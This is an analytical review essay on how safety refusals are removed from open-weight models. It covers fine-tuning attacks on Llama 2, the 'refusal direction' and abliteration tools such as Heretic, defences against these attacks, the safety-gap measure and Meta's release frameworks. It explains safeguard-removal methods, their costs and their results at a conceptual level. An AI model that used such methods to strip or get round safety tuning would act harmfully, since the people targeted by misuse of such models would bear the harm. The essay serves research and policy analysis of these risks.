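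Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the loss of safety but do not decide between them. The model may forget earlier training while learning new material, or training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to decline requests. In either case, a well-meaning developer can repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning and mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Adding safety examples recovered part of the loss when Qi and colleagues tried it on OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo.

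A developer might say of the deliberate attacks that it never claimed to stop determined adversaries, but this defense does not cover harmless fine-tuning, which Meta's own guide had encouraged.

### From a willing model to a dangerous one

The experiments refute the assumption that the model people use will refuse harmful requests as the tested model did. They do not show that releasing Llama 2 was dangerous, because a model that complies with a harmful request may give a wrong answer, or a correct one that anyone could have found with a search engine. Volkov warns that his measure would count gibberish as a success.

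Two of the teams assessed the quality of the answers. Yang and colleagues had two people rate how harmful the modified 13-billion-parameter model's answers were, and the raters put 76 per cent in the most extreme category. An evaluator in the study by Gade and colleagues found the modified model's answers moderately to very helpful. These ratings show that the answers were on topic and either offensive or apparently useful, but not that someone who followed them would succeed.

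The researchers disagreed about how much harm Llama 2 could do. Gade and colleagues thought it was probably already capable of harm at scale, especially through deception, harassment and disinformation, but said the severity was unknown. Lermen and colleagues wrote in a 2024 revision of their paper that the scope of misuse from models at the time was limited, citing studies by the research institute RAND and by OpenAI on how much language models help with biological attacks. Both teams agreed that later models would be more dangerous and that developers should assess the risks of fine-tuning before release.

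Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, tried to connect refusal removal to a specific catastrophe. They held a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where 17 participants tried to find out how someone could obtain the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus and release it. The participants ranged from novices to graduate students in synthetic biology, and none specialised in virology. The organisers chose the 1918 virus because it killed tens of millions of people but would be unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today, since most people have some immunity to its descendants.

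Each participant had one to three hours and used two models side by side, the unmodified 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and a version whose refusals another developer had already removed for about $200. Gopal and colleagues had trained the second model further on virology papers for about $20 more. They told participants to state their pretended malicious purpose openly, so that the unmodified model would behave like a future model with reliable safeguards. Participants could search the web for papers and other material that the models mentioned. Afterwards the organisers compared the conversations with a private checklist of the information an attacker would need.

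Eleven participants followed the instruction to make only openly malicious requests. The unmodified model almost always refused these requests, while the modified one nearly always tried to help. All but one participant found the modified model much more helpful. None of them obtained everything on the checklist for any route to the virus, though one came very close. Members of the team, who knew what to ask and could recognise false answers, got complete information for one route from the modified model in under an hour. Participants lost a lot of time to invented references and facts. The additional training on virology papers did not lead to appreciable improvement.

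The study had no comparison group with only internet access, so it does not measure uplift. Participants may have learned just as much, just as quickly, with a search engine, and Gopal and colleagues acknowledge that public sources contain enough information to map out several routes to the virus. The study also does not cleanly compare the two models, since participants could use either model's answers to write their next question.

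Gopal and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, saying they never claimed the information was otherwise unattainable. They argue that a language model makes it easier to find and understand, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy and feasible. That is plausible, and it is why many people use chatbots for things they could look up. But it is a claim about uplift, and testing it required a comparison group with access only to the internet. The study also covered only planning, with participants writing questions and reading answers. An attacker would still have needed suitable laboratory skills.

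The hackathon supports the narrower claim that Llama 2 contained information relevant to a serious biological threat, that safety tuning kept it from people who asked for it openly, and that about $200 of further training removed that obstacle. Gopal and colleagues' strongest claim is about future models and relies on extrapolation. They concede that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the point at which open release does more harm than good. They still recommend making developers who release weights liable for catastrophes above a set size, whoever causes them, and requiring those developers to insure against that liability.

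These experiments may also understate what an attacker could do, because most of them removed refusals without trying to make the model better at anything harmful. Gade and colleagues expected that training aimed at deception or harassment could make the model significantly more effective at those. The hackathon's virology training did try to add a harmful capability, but it was a cheap attempt on a weak model, so its failure is little evidence of what a well-funded team could achieve. The experiments therefore don't establish a minimum for the harm Llama 2 could do in practice or a maximum for how harmful an attacker could make it.

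### The defence of open release

Yang and colleagues support open release despite these results, and present their attack as a reason to develop better safeguards. They suggest filtering harmful text out of the training data and building models that stop working if someone retrains them for harm. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act later. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes both this conclusion and the fine-tuning experiments. The two are compatible, since refusals can be easy to remove from models that are not yet dangerous enough to restrict.

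A more direct reply is that hosted models have the same weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a defence of open weights, grants that fine-tuning removes safeguards but points out that Qi and colleagues did the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with only ten examples and at a cost of less than $0.20. On this view, restricting weight releases closes one route but doesn't fix the underlying vulnerability, because most commercial developers also let customers fine-tune their models.

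This argument is right that safety tuning is no harder to remove from a hosted model, and a developer that sells fine-tuning should not rely on it either. It is weaker as an argument for releasing weights, because the developer of a hosted model can still respond to an attack, even if imperfectly. OpenAI's checks flagged none of the harmful examples in the attack, but Qi and colleagues told the company about their results before publishing them.

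*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* compares hosted and open-weight models and describes removing safety tuning as "far cheaper and irreversible when weights are public". Irreversibility is the more important difference. The claim about price is doubtful, since the attack on the hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than a dollar, while early attacks on the larger Llama 2 models cost up to $200.

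### How reviews of 2025 and 2026 treat the finding

No review from these two years treats the finding as specific to Llama 2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes safeguards as much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. It adds that many users will lack the skill or motive to remove them, and that highly motivated attackers are the real concern. It also warns that attackers may study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed ones, a danger the Llama experiments did not cover.

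Developers and academics have since tried to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning, but according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025), fewer than 100 examples can reverse these techniques too. Tse and colleagues therefore require any safeguard built into an open-weight model to survive adversarial fine-tuning.

The recommendation that Lermen, Gade and their colleagues made in 2023 has also become standard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to analyse the harm the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Developers were slower to adopt the recommendation. Almost two years after the first experiments on Llama 2, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which introduces software for testing open-weight models with and without their safeguards,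 found no sign in public documents that the leading developers were rigorously evaluating the safety of such models.

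## The refusal direction and its spread to public tools

The fine-tuning experiments did not show how a model produces a refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced refusals to one direction in the model's activations. They studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights from five families: Llama 2, Llama 3, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the Chinese Yi models.

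At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of changes to those numbers. Earlier researchers had found directions that track a text's sentiment, topic or language. Arditi and colleagues compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions and found, in each model, a direction that separated the two groups and also controlled whether the model refused.

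### Evidence in both senses

They first gave the models 100 harmful requests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, but refusal rates fell sharply when the direction was suppressed. They then strengthened the direction and gave the models 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse these too. A Gemma model asked for three physical benefits of yoga declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

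The second experiment suggests that the direction controls refusal, because strengthening it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. The first experiment alone is weaker evidence, since suppressing the direction might stop refusals merely because it is one of many things they depend on.

In a separate test, Arditi and colleagues measured how often permanently modified models complied with 159 harmful requests. Compliance rose from 7–9.5 per cent to 78–84 per cent across the three Qwen models. The Llama 2 results depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, in which Meta had included safety guidelines. The modified 70-billion-parameter model complied with only 4.4 per cent of requests with that prompt and 62.9 per cent without it. The higher figure is the relevant one for a weight release, because anyone running the model can leave the prompt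 out.

Removing the refusal direction hardly changed the models' general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores moved by at most 1.4 points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and by at most 1.5 points in school mathematics, and some scores rose. Only scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell consistently, by 1 to 3.5 points in these models. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models tend to refuse.

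The researchers also examined a jailbreak that works through the prompt alone, by adding a string of apparently meaningless text to the end of a harmful request. In the smallest Qwen model, this string suppressed the refusal direction by drawing the model's attention away from the request and towards the string. They tested just one string on one model, so this is only weak evidence that some jailbreaks and some changes to the weights exploit the same weakness.

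### What this added to the fine-tuning results

Unlike fine-tuning, suppressing the refusal direction requires no training run and no examples of harmful answers, only sample requests. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5, compared with up to $200 for the early fine-tuning attacks.

Suppressing the refusal direction also does less damage to a model than fine-tuning. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the two methods on harmless trivia questions, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. An automatic judge rated 93 per cent of the original model's answers as good, 92 per cent after suppression, and 70 per cent after fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. But suppression did not work on the smallest Qwen 2.5, which has half a billion parameters, because the FAR.AI team found no direction that it could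 remove without disturbing answers to harmless requests.

Arditi and colleagues thought their method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing refusals and did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights. That was right for capable attackers, for whom $200 was never much of an obstacle, but less so for everyone else. The method needs no training data or training run, so it is easy to turn into software that people with no knowledge of machine learning can use.

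### More than one direction

The paper's title claims more than later work supports. Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and were unsure whether the direction represented refusal or something like "harm" or "danger". Zhao and colleagues studied this question in 2025. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that they found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and that a jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the activations still marked the request as harmful.

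Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of by comparing average activations. They found cones, wedge-shaped regions of the activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They also found several directions that work independently, so that suppressing the others leaves each one undisturbed. Right angles between directions don't guarantee this, because the directions can still affect each other as activations pass through later layers.

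A model may also refuse a request because it is incomplete or asks for something the model can't do, rather than because it is harmful. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. In a Gemma 2 model, the similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected the manner of refusal. Suppressing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests in the other categories.

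These findings don't make safety tuning harder to remove. The direction that Wollschläger and colleagues found by optimisation did about 40 per cent less damage to TruthfulQA scores than the original one, so an attacker who used their method would get a slightly better model. The refusals that survived in Joad and colleagues' experiments are mostly ones an attacker has no reason to remove, such as requests for missing information.

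### Attempts to make the direction harder to remove

If refusals are fragile because they depend on so little of the model, one remedy is to make them depend on more of it. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that ordinary refusals were easy to remove because their wording was short and formulaic. (Abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration", is the popular name for removing the refusal direction.) They trained three small models on 4,289 longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason, together with 5,711 harmless examples. After abliteration, the ordinary versions refused 14 to 21 per cent of harmful requests, while the retrained versions refused 91 to 97 per cent. Abliteration also reduced general ability more in the retrained models.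 The Llama 2 version, for instance, lost 4.6 points on MMLU, against 0.7 for the ordinary model.

Other researchers try to mislead the attacker about where the direction is. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the activations that trigger refusal with random substitutes and adjusts later parts of the model to match. This raised the refusal score after an attack by about 2 points on Llama 3 8B and by nearly 15 on Gemma 2 9B. On Gemma, however, usefulness fell more than on Llama, and the rate of harmful output stayed about the same. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, add a strong false signal so that an attacker removes the decoy and leaves the refusal mechanism alone. On Llama 3 8B, this cut the success rate of the standard attack from 85 to 1.8 per cent. Against an attacker who re-estimates the direction after each removal,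 the worst-case success rate was 65 per cent.

The decoy also protects a model only if nobody outside the developer has its original weights. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the developer releases only the hardened weights, which is impossible for a model it has already published.

The broadest comparison so far comes from JPMorgan. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tested seven defences against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their own defence aims to make harmful and harmless requests look alike along the direction an attacker would estimate. It reduces the quantity

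separability = (difference between the two groups' averages)² / (sum of their variances)

while further terms in the training keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones. The model then has to base its refusals on something that removing the direction does not touch.

These defences are hard to score because a broken model also gives few harmful answers. One earlier defence brought harmful compliance on a small Llama model close to zero, but the model also refused 86 per cent of harmless requests. Brugere and colleagues therefore combined harmfulness, coherence, relevance, needless refusals and retained knowledge in one score. By that measure, every defence except their own, INSEP, did worse than no defence on at least two of the eight models. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the harm score after the standard attack was 0.80 both for the undefended model and for the one protected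 by representation rerouting, a well-known method, though a search for better settings considerably improved that method's overall result. INSEP lowered the harm score to 0.05, and to 0.17 against Heretic, an automated public tool.

These are the best results yet, but the same people designed the defence and the benchmark, and the attacks mostly used prompts that overlapped with the defence's training data. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model. Neither they nor Muhamed and colleagues tested fine-tuning, which both groups treat as a separate threat. A developer can't choose which method an attacker will use, so if an hour of fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, they are still easy to remove even if abliteration fails. Such a defence might still stop people who rely on a ready-made tool.

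### From the laboratory to a two-line command

According to Brugere and colleagues, a guide that Maxime Labonne published on Hugging Face in June 2024 popularised abliteration. The following year, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a tool that automatically searches for settings that remove refusals while preserving the model's other behaviour. Users need to type only two lines to run it.

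In 2026 the Financial Times, working with the AI safety company Alice, removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The Irish Times reprinted the report as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The modified Llama responded to questions about a lethal poison that the original had declined, and an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 produced code for stealing credit card details. The tests showed only that the modified models would respond to such requests.

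Several counts show how far the practice has spread, though they come from different people and measure different things:

- Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 modified models, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times.
- The US broadcaster NPR, in a report carried as WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, put the number of abliterated models listed on Hugging Face at over 6,000, against about 600 in 2024. It does not name whoever did the counting.
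- NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumber those whose safeguards people removed by other methods.

A tenfold rise within about two years is too large to be explained by bias or double counting, though either may inflate the figures. Weidmann has an interest in his tool looking popular, one person or automated system may download the same model many times, and a listing may be a second copy of a model in another file format.

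There is much less evidence about what people do with these models. NPR's examples are anecdotes. Several X users said they had generated pornography, and someone in a chat room sympathetic to the Islamic State claimed to have researched explosives. The models also have lawful uses. Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, mentions cybersecurity research, and an NCITE scientist says police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Weidmann compares AI to a search engine and objects to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask.

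He also claims to have removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If that is typical, a developer has to assume that a version without refusals will be public the day it releases the weights. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said that its models undergo rigorous safety evaluations before launch. Those evaluations cover this risk only if they also test a version of the model with its refusals removed.

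### The safety gap

The FAR.AI team built its toolkit for that kind of test. It defines the safety gap as the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. Ideally one would measure this by asking for dangerous instructions and having experts check the answers, but the team knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could itself be a security risk. It used a substitute:

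effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless, so they measure knowledge separately from willingness. The compliance rate comes from a second set of openly dangerous questions, 283 of them about biological weapons. An automatic judge decides whether the model complied.

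The table gives the biology results for two model families. The scores and gaps are calculated by multiplying the published rates, so small differences are due to rounding. All the stripped models are abliterated except Llama 3.1 405B, which the team could only fine-tune.

| Model | Accuracy, intact and stripped | Compliance, intact and stripped | Score, intact and stripped | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
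| Llama 3.2 1B | 57%, 56% | 2%, 67% | 0.01, 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66%, 66% | 3%, 85% | 0.02, 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73%, 74% | 0%, 98% | 0.00, 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82%, 82% | 18%, 99% | 0.15, 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85%, 85% | 3%, 80% | 0.03, 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67%, 65% | 75%, 92% | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75%, 74% | 43%, 99% | 0.32, 0.73 | 0.41 |
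| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81%, 81% | 20%, 100% | 0.16, 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84%, 84% | 21%, 98% | 0.18, 0.82 | 0.65 |

Removing the safeguards left accuracy almost unchanged at every model size, so safety tuning had not removed the knowledge here either. The FAR.AI team concludes that the gap between how often the modified and intact models comply with dangerous requests widens as models grow. This holds from the smallest models to the largest, but not at every step. Llama 3.3 70B has a smaller gap than the 8-billion-parameter model because its intact version already complied with 18 per cent of the dangerous requests. In the Qwen family, much of the widening comes from the larger intact models refusing more often.

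A small gap can therefore mean that a model is harmless or that its safety tuning was poor, as with the smallest Qwen in the table. For a decision about releasing weights, the stripped model's score is more useful than the gap, and among the abliterated models that score rises with size in both families. It is still a rough measure, because a model that complied fully but guessed among the four options would get a quarter of the questions right and score 0.25. The FAR.AI team adds that the score may be too high if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones.

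Harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals, as it had in the earlier experiments on Llama 2. After training on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, many of them refusals, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 86 per cent of the biological weapons questions.

The score stayed below 0.05 for most of the intact Llama models, whatever their size. A developer that tested only the released versions would have seen almost no increase in danger between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, even though the score without safeguards roughly doubled over that range. By 2026 some developers were testing refusal-suppressed versions of their own models before release.

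## Llama 3 to Muse Glimmer: Meta's later risk assessments

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3 models with up to 405 billion weights. By then, researchers had been removing the refusals from Meta's models for nine months. For Llama 2, Meta had mostly measured how often the chat model gave an unacceptable answer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper, also reported two studies of uplift. A finding of no uplift can support a release even if the refusals are later removed, provided the model studied was as willing to help as the one an attacker would use.

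### The uplift studies

In the cyber study, novice and expert attackers each attempted two different simulated hacking challenges of similar difficulty, the first with only the internet and the second with both the internet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3. Meta's companion paper on cybersecurity, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), reports that Llama 3 did not appear to raise the success rate of attacks significantly above that of people using the open web without a language model. The hackathon on the 1918 influenza virus had not included this comparison.

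Using the same people in both stages removes differences in skill between groups, but the order of the stages can then affect the results. Practice on the first challenge would have made Llama 3 look more useful than it was, so practice cannot explain the lack of uplift. Tiredness or a slightly harder second challenge could. A statistically insignificant result also does not rule out a moderate effect, particularly if there are few participants.

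The Llama 3 paper describes the model the participants used as a virtual assistant, which suggests it was the chat model with its safety tuning in place. If so, it may have refused requests that a modified version would have answered, and the study would understate how much the model could help an attacker. The understatement may be small for hacking. Meta warned that users could induce Llama 3 models to act as "cyberattack co-pilots", so the tuned model evidently helped with some attacks. A simulated exercise also gives a model less reason to refuse than a real target would.

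Refusals are a bigger problem for Meta's second study, on chemical and biological weapons. The study tested whether Llama 3 could "meaningfully increase the capabilities of actors to plan such attacks". The unmodified Llama 2 had refused almost every openly malicious request at the influenza hackathon. If Llama 3 behaved similarly, a study that left its refusals in place would partly measure them. A finding of no uplift would also apply only to the planning of attacks.

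Meta separately tested whether the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models could carry out a ransomware attack on their own. Each model wrote and ran commands on one machine, chose each new command based on the results of the last, and tried to break into a second machine with known vulnerabilities. The test covered four phases, from scanning the network to what an intruder does after getting in. Meta published the code, so outsiders can repeat the test on a copy of Llama 3 after removing its refusals.

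As Meta describes them, neither study gave participants a model with extra training in the harmful subject. The results are therefore better evidence about people who download Llama 3 and use it than about people who first train it further in that subject.

### Llama Guard and the system around the model

With Llama 3, Meta also released Llama Guard 3, a set of models that check text for other models. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026), a comparison of ten Llama models, explains that an ordinary Llama model answers a prompt, while a Llama Guard model labels it "safe" or "unsafe". A company can send each request to Llama Guard first and pass it to the ordinary model only if the label is "safe". Llama Guard 3 has versions with 1 and 8 billion weights, so the check takes little computation compared with running the largest Llama.

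Meta recommended this arrangement to cloud companies that host Llama 3 for their customers. It suits these companies because they control the servers, so customers cannot switch the check off and the companies can log blocked requests. Llama Guard also has an advantage over safety tuning for developers who adapt Llama 3 to their own product, because it is a separate model and fine-tuning Llama 3 does not change its weights.

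Llama Guard cannot support a decision to publish weights, because a hostile user who runs Llama 3 at home can leave it out, which is even easier than removing safety tuning. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Meta first cites the lack of measured uplift, then presents Llama Guard as something that hosts "may still want" to reduce misuse, and does not use it to justify the release.

### The Frontier AI Framework

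Meta had no public rule for what result would stop a release until it published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025. At the AI summit in Seoul, it had committed to identifying thresholds for intolerable risk, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*.

Meta built the framework around catastrophic outcomes in two areas. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, lists the three for chemistry and biology:

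- people with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact,
- highly skilled people obtain biological weapons as harmful as known high-impact agents, and
- highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new properties.

The cyber outcomes included a fully automated break-in to a large company's network that follows best security practice. The forum post's author thought the cyber threshold was very high and the planned mitigations were unpromising. The Center for AI Policy welcomed Meta's concession that some models might be too dangerous to release, but objected that the framework covered only misuse and neglected what AI agents might do.

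On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced this framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds loss of control as a third area. The change log describes how Meta's responses to each level of risk changed.

| Risk level | Response in February 2025 | Response in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

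Meta also changed how it assigns models to the upper levels. In 2025 the main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which Meta defines as being an essential controlling factor in the outcome. In 2026 it became whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one, which Meta defines as being a material factor. The new threshold is lower because a model that helps an attacker a great deal can meet it even if the attacker could manage without that model, for instance by using a rival's.

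Meta's responses became more permissive, though less so for high-risk models than the table suggests. DevX (2025) reported that the first framework already allowed Meta to release a high-risk model once mitigations had reduced its risk to moderate. The larger change was for critical-risk models, which Meta had promised to stop developing until they became less dangerous.

A risk assessment for an open release depends on what counts as a mitigation, because the filters, rate limits and identity checks that Meta lists in the 2026 framework work only on a hosted model.

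### A promise to test fine-tuned versions

In its April framework, Meta assumes that an adversary facing a closed deployment can send prompts and use the best available jailbreaks. For open weights, it assumes the adversary can also change the model's behaviour through further training. Meta promises that when it considers releasing weights, it will train the model in the dangerous subject itself, to try to "upper bound the capabilities of the model". It may also train a version that does not refuse. OpenAI had run its own form of this test on gpt-oss before Meta made this promise.

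The cyber section gives the most detailed procedure. Meta tests the base model for internal use, adds tools and supporting software for a model it will host, and adds fine-tuning on top of both for a model whose weights it will publish. It starts with simple challenges that have a single target and few defences. A model stays at "moderate or lower" if it scores below 75 per cent on pass@10 in every category of these challenges. Pass@10 is the probability of solving a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

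pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

A model that succeeds in 10 per cent of single attempts scores about 65 per cent on this measure, and one that succeeds in 13 per cent reaches 75 per cent. Near the threshold, fine-tuning that adds only three percentage points to the single-attempt success rate could move a model into the next stage, so leaving out the fine-tuning could change the result.

A model that reaches 75 per cent in any category is provisionally high-risk until Meta tests it on harder tasks. Meta confirms the rating if, for example, the model breaks through a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off the standard alarms, or writes working code that exploits a critical flaw in widely used software.

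Meta is less clear about what would make a high-risk model acceptable as an open release. Its example criterion for biology uses a refusal test called BioTIER. A model above the moderate risk level must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent of the time under each attack in a typical set. Meta says it may demand more where the deployment context increases the risk. Higher thresholds would not help with open weights, because users can remove the safety tuning, as experiments on Llama 2 had shown.

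If Meta applied its own description of the adversary consistently, it would have to rule out this criterion for open weights, because mitigations must withstand realistic attacks and ordinary refusals do not withstand further training. Meta would then have to keep a high-risk model closed unless the model had some other protection, such as a lack of dangerous knowledge or safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Meta does not draw this conclusion in the framework.

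One day after publishing the framework, Meta released Muse Spark, its first model from a reorganised AI laboratory, and kept the weights closed. *Life After Llama* describes the release as a turn away from Meta's strategy with Llama, and reports concern among developers who had built on the open models. Meta assessed Muse Spark under the new framework, according to its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*. The promise about fine-tuning did not yet apply to any open release.

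### Muse Glimmer

That release came on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on one consumer graphics card. It was Meta's first open model in more than a year, according to SiliconANGLE. Meta trained Glimmer to reproduce the predictions of a larger model, Muse Spark, a method called distillation. Meta built Glimmer for agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in several steps.

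Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for openness in an essay published the same day. According to Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*, he said that treating an extreme concentration of power as the only safe path for AI would be a mistake, and that restricting open models would help Chinese developers. His point about concentration is similar to one Meta made for Llama 2.

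Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, contains the safety assessment. It states that Glimmer is not "Frontier AI" under Meta's framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. A model counts as frontier if it is likely to be more capable in a catastrophic risk area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models anywhere, is likely to match a model that Meta has already found dangerous without mitigations, or took at least 10^26 operations to train.

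Glimmer's training was almost certainly too small to meet the last condition. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the technical report, describes scaling experiments for this design with 550 tokens of training text per weight. At that ratio, and with the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the total would be

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (550 × 30 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^24

or about 3 per cent of the threshold.

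Meta made its promises about fine-tuning for frontier models, so they don't cover Glimmer, which falls outside the definition. A developer can therefore keep its best model closed and publish its second best without those promises applying, even though attackers can retrain only the published model. Meta assessed Glimmer anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it moderate or lower in all three areas.

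For cyber and loss of control, Meta inferred these ratings from the first version of Muse Spark, which had received the same ones and is broadly the stronger model. The inference is reasonable for the two models as Meta built them, but Muse Spark was closed when Meta rated it, and the cyber procedure does not require fine-tuning for a closed model. If someone fine-tuned Glimmer for hacking, it might become better at hacking than the Muse Spark that Meta rated, even if it remained worse at nearly everything else. The inference would be sound if Meta had fine-tuned Muse Spark in the same way, or if Glimmer were so far behind that no plausible amount of training could close the gap, but the card shows neither.

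Meta tested Glimmer's knowledge of chemistry and biology. It compared Glimmer with open-weight models of similar size from Google and Alibaba, and with Moonshot AI's far larger Kimi K3. The table shows four of the six benchmarks. The full results come from the copy of the model card in *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a version of the model repackaged by the software company Unsloth.

| Benchmark | Muse Glimmer 30B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
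|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (virology) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Glimmer scored below Kimi K3 on all six, and Meta concluded that it was "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". This is a marginal-risk argument, much better documented than Google's for the first Gemma. An attacker can already download and modify all of Meta's comparison models.

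Kimi K3 is the less convincing baseline because it is far too large to run on one graphics card, and Meta designed Glimmer for people who have only one. Gemma and Qwen are the relevant comparisons for those users. Glimmer scores lower than Gemma in virology and chemistry, but on laboratory protocols it scores 4.4 points higher than Gemma and 11.1 points higher than Qwen. These results are consistent with Meta's description of Glimmer as approximately in line with its size class, but they do not show that the release added nothing.

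Meta also changed the baseline after Llama 3, which made the test easier to pass. It compared Llama 3 with the open web alone, so any help from the model would have counted. It compared Glimmer with other open-weight models, so only help beyond theirs counts, and small increases can add up over successive releases. Glimmer scored 86.5 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, and the FAR.AI team measured 85 per cent for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The two teams tested separately, so the comparison is approximate, but a model that runs on a home computer now has about as much of this knowledge as a very large model had in 2024.

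Besides making the comparison, Meta tested the bottlenecks that would otherwise deter or defeat real attackers, and again rated the risk moderate or lower. The card refers readers to the report on Muse Spark for the methods.

The card describes no test on modified weights. Meta says in its framework that risk assessments typically use a version without safety mitigations, so the benchmark scores may come from a version of Glimmer that did not refuse harmful requests. Even then, the scores would reflect the model's knowledge at release, not what further training could add. The card does describe the safety tuning, which combined curated examples with reinforcement learning, much like Llama 2-Chat's.

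The release differed from Llama 2's in two ways. The card lists no separate base model among the published files, so users can't simply download a version without safety tuning, as they could with Llama 2, though they can get the same result by removing refusals from the tuned model. Meta also chose the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what people use a model for. This change removed little protection, because the prohibitions attached to Llama 2 had been hard to enforce.

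### Muse Spark with open weights

On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of a version of Muse Spark itself. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model has 816 billion weights, uses 42 billion of them at a time, and runs on two high-end desktop computers. Meta could not cite weak capabilities to justify this release, as it had for Glimmer. Under the April framework, releasing the weights of a closed frontier model would call for an updated report and for training the model in dangerous subjects to estimate its limits.

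Meta says it evaluated the model under a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework and that the model met the thresholds for release. The announcement does not describe a test of a modified version. Meta refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report soon.

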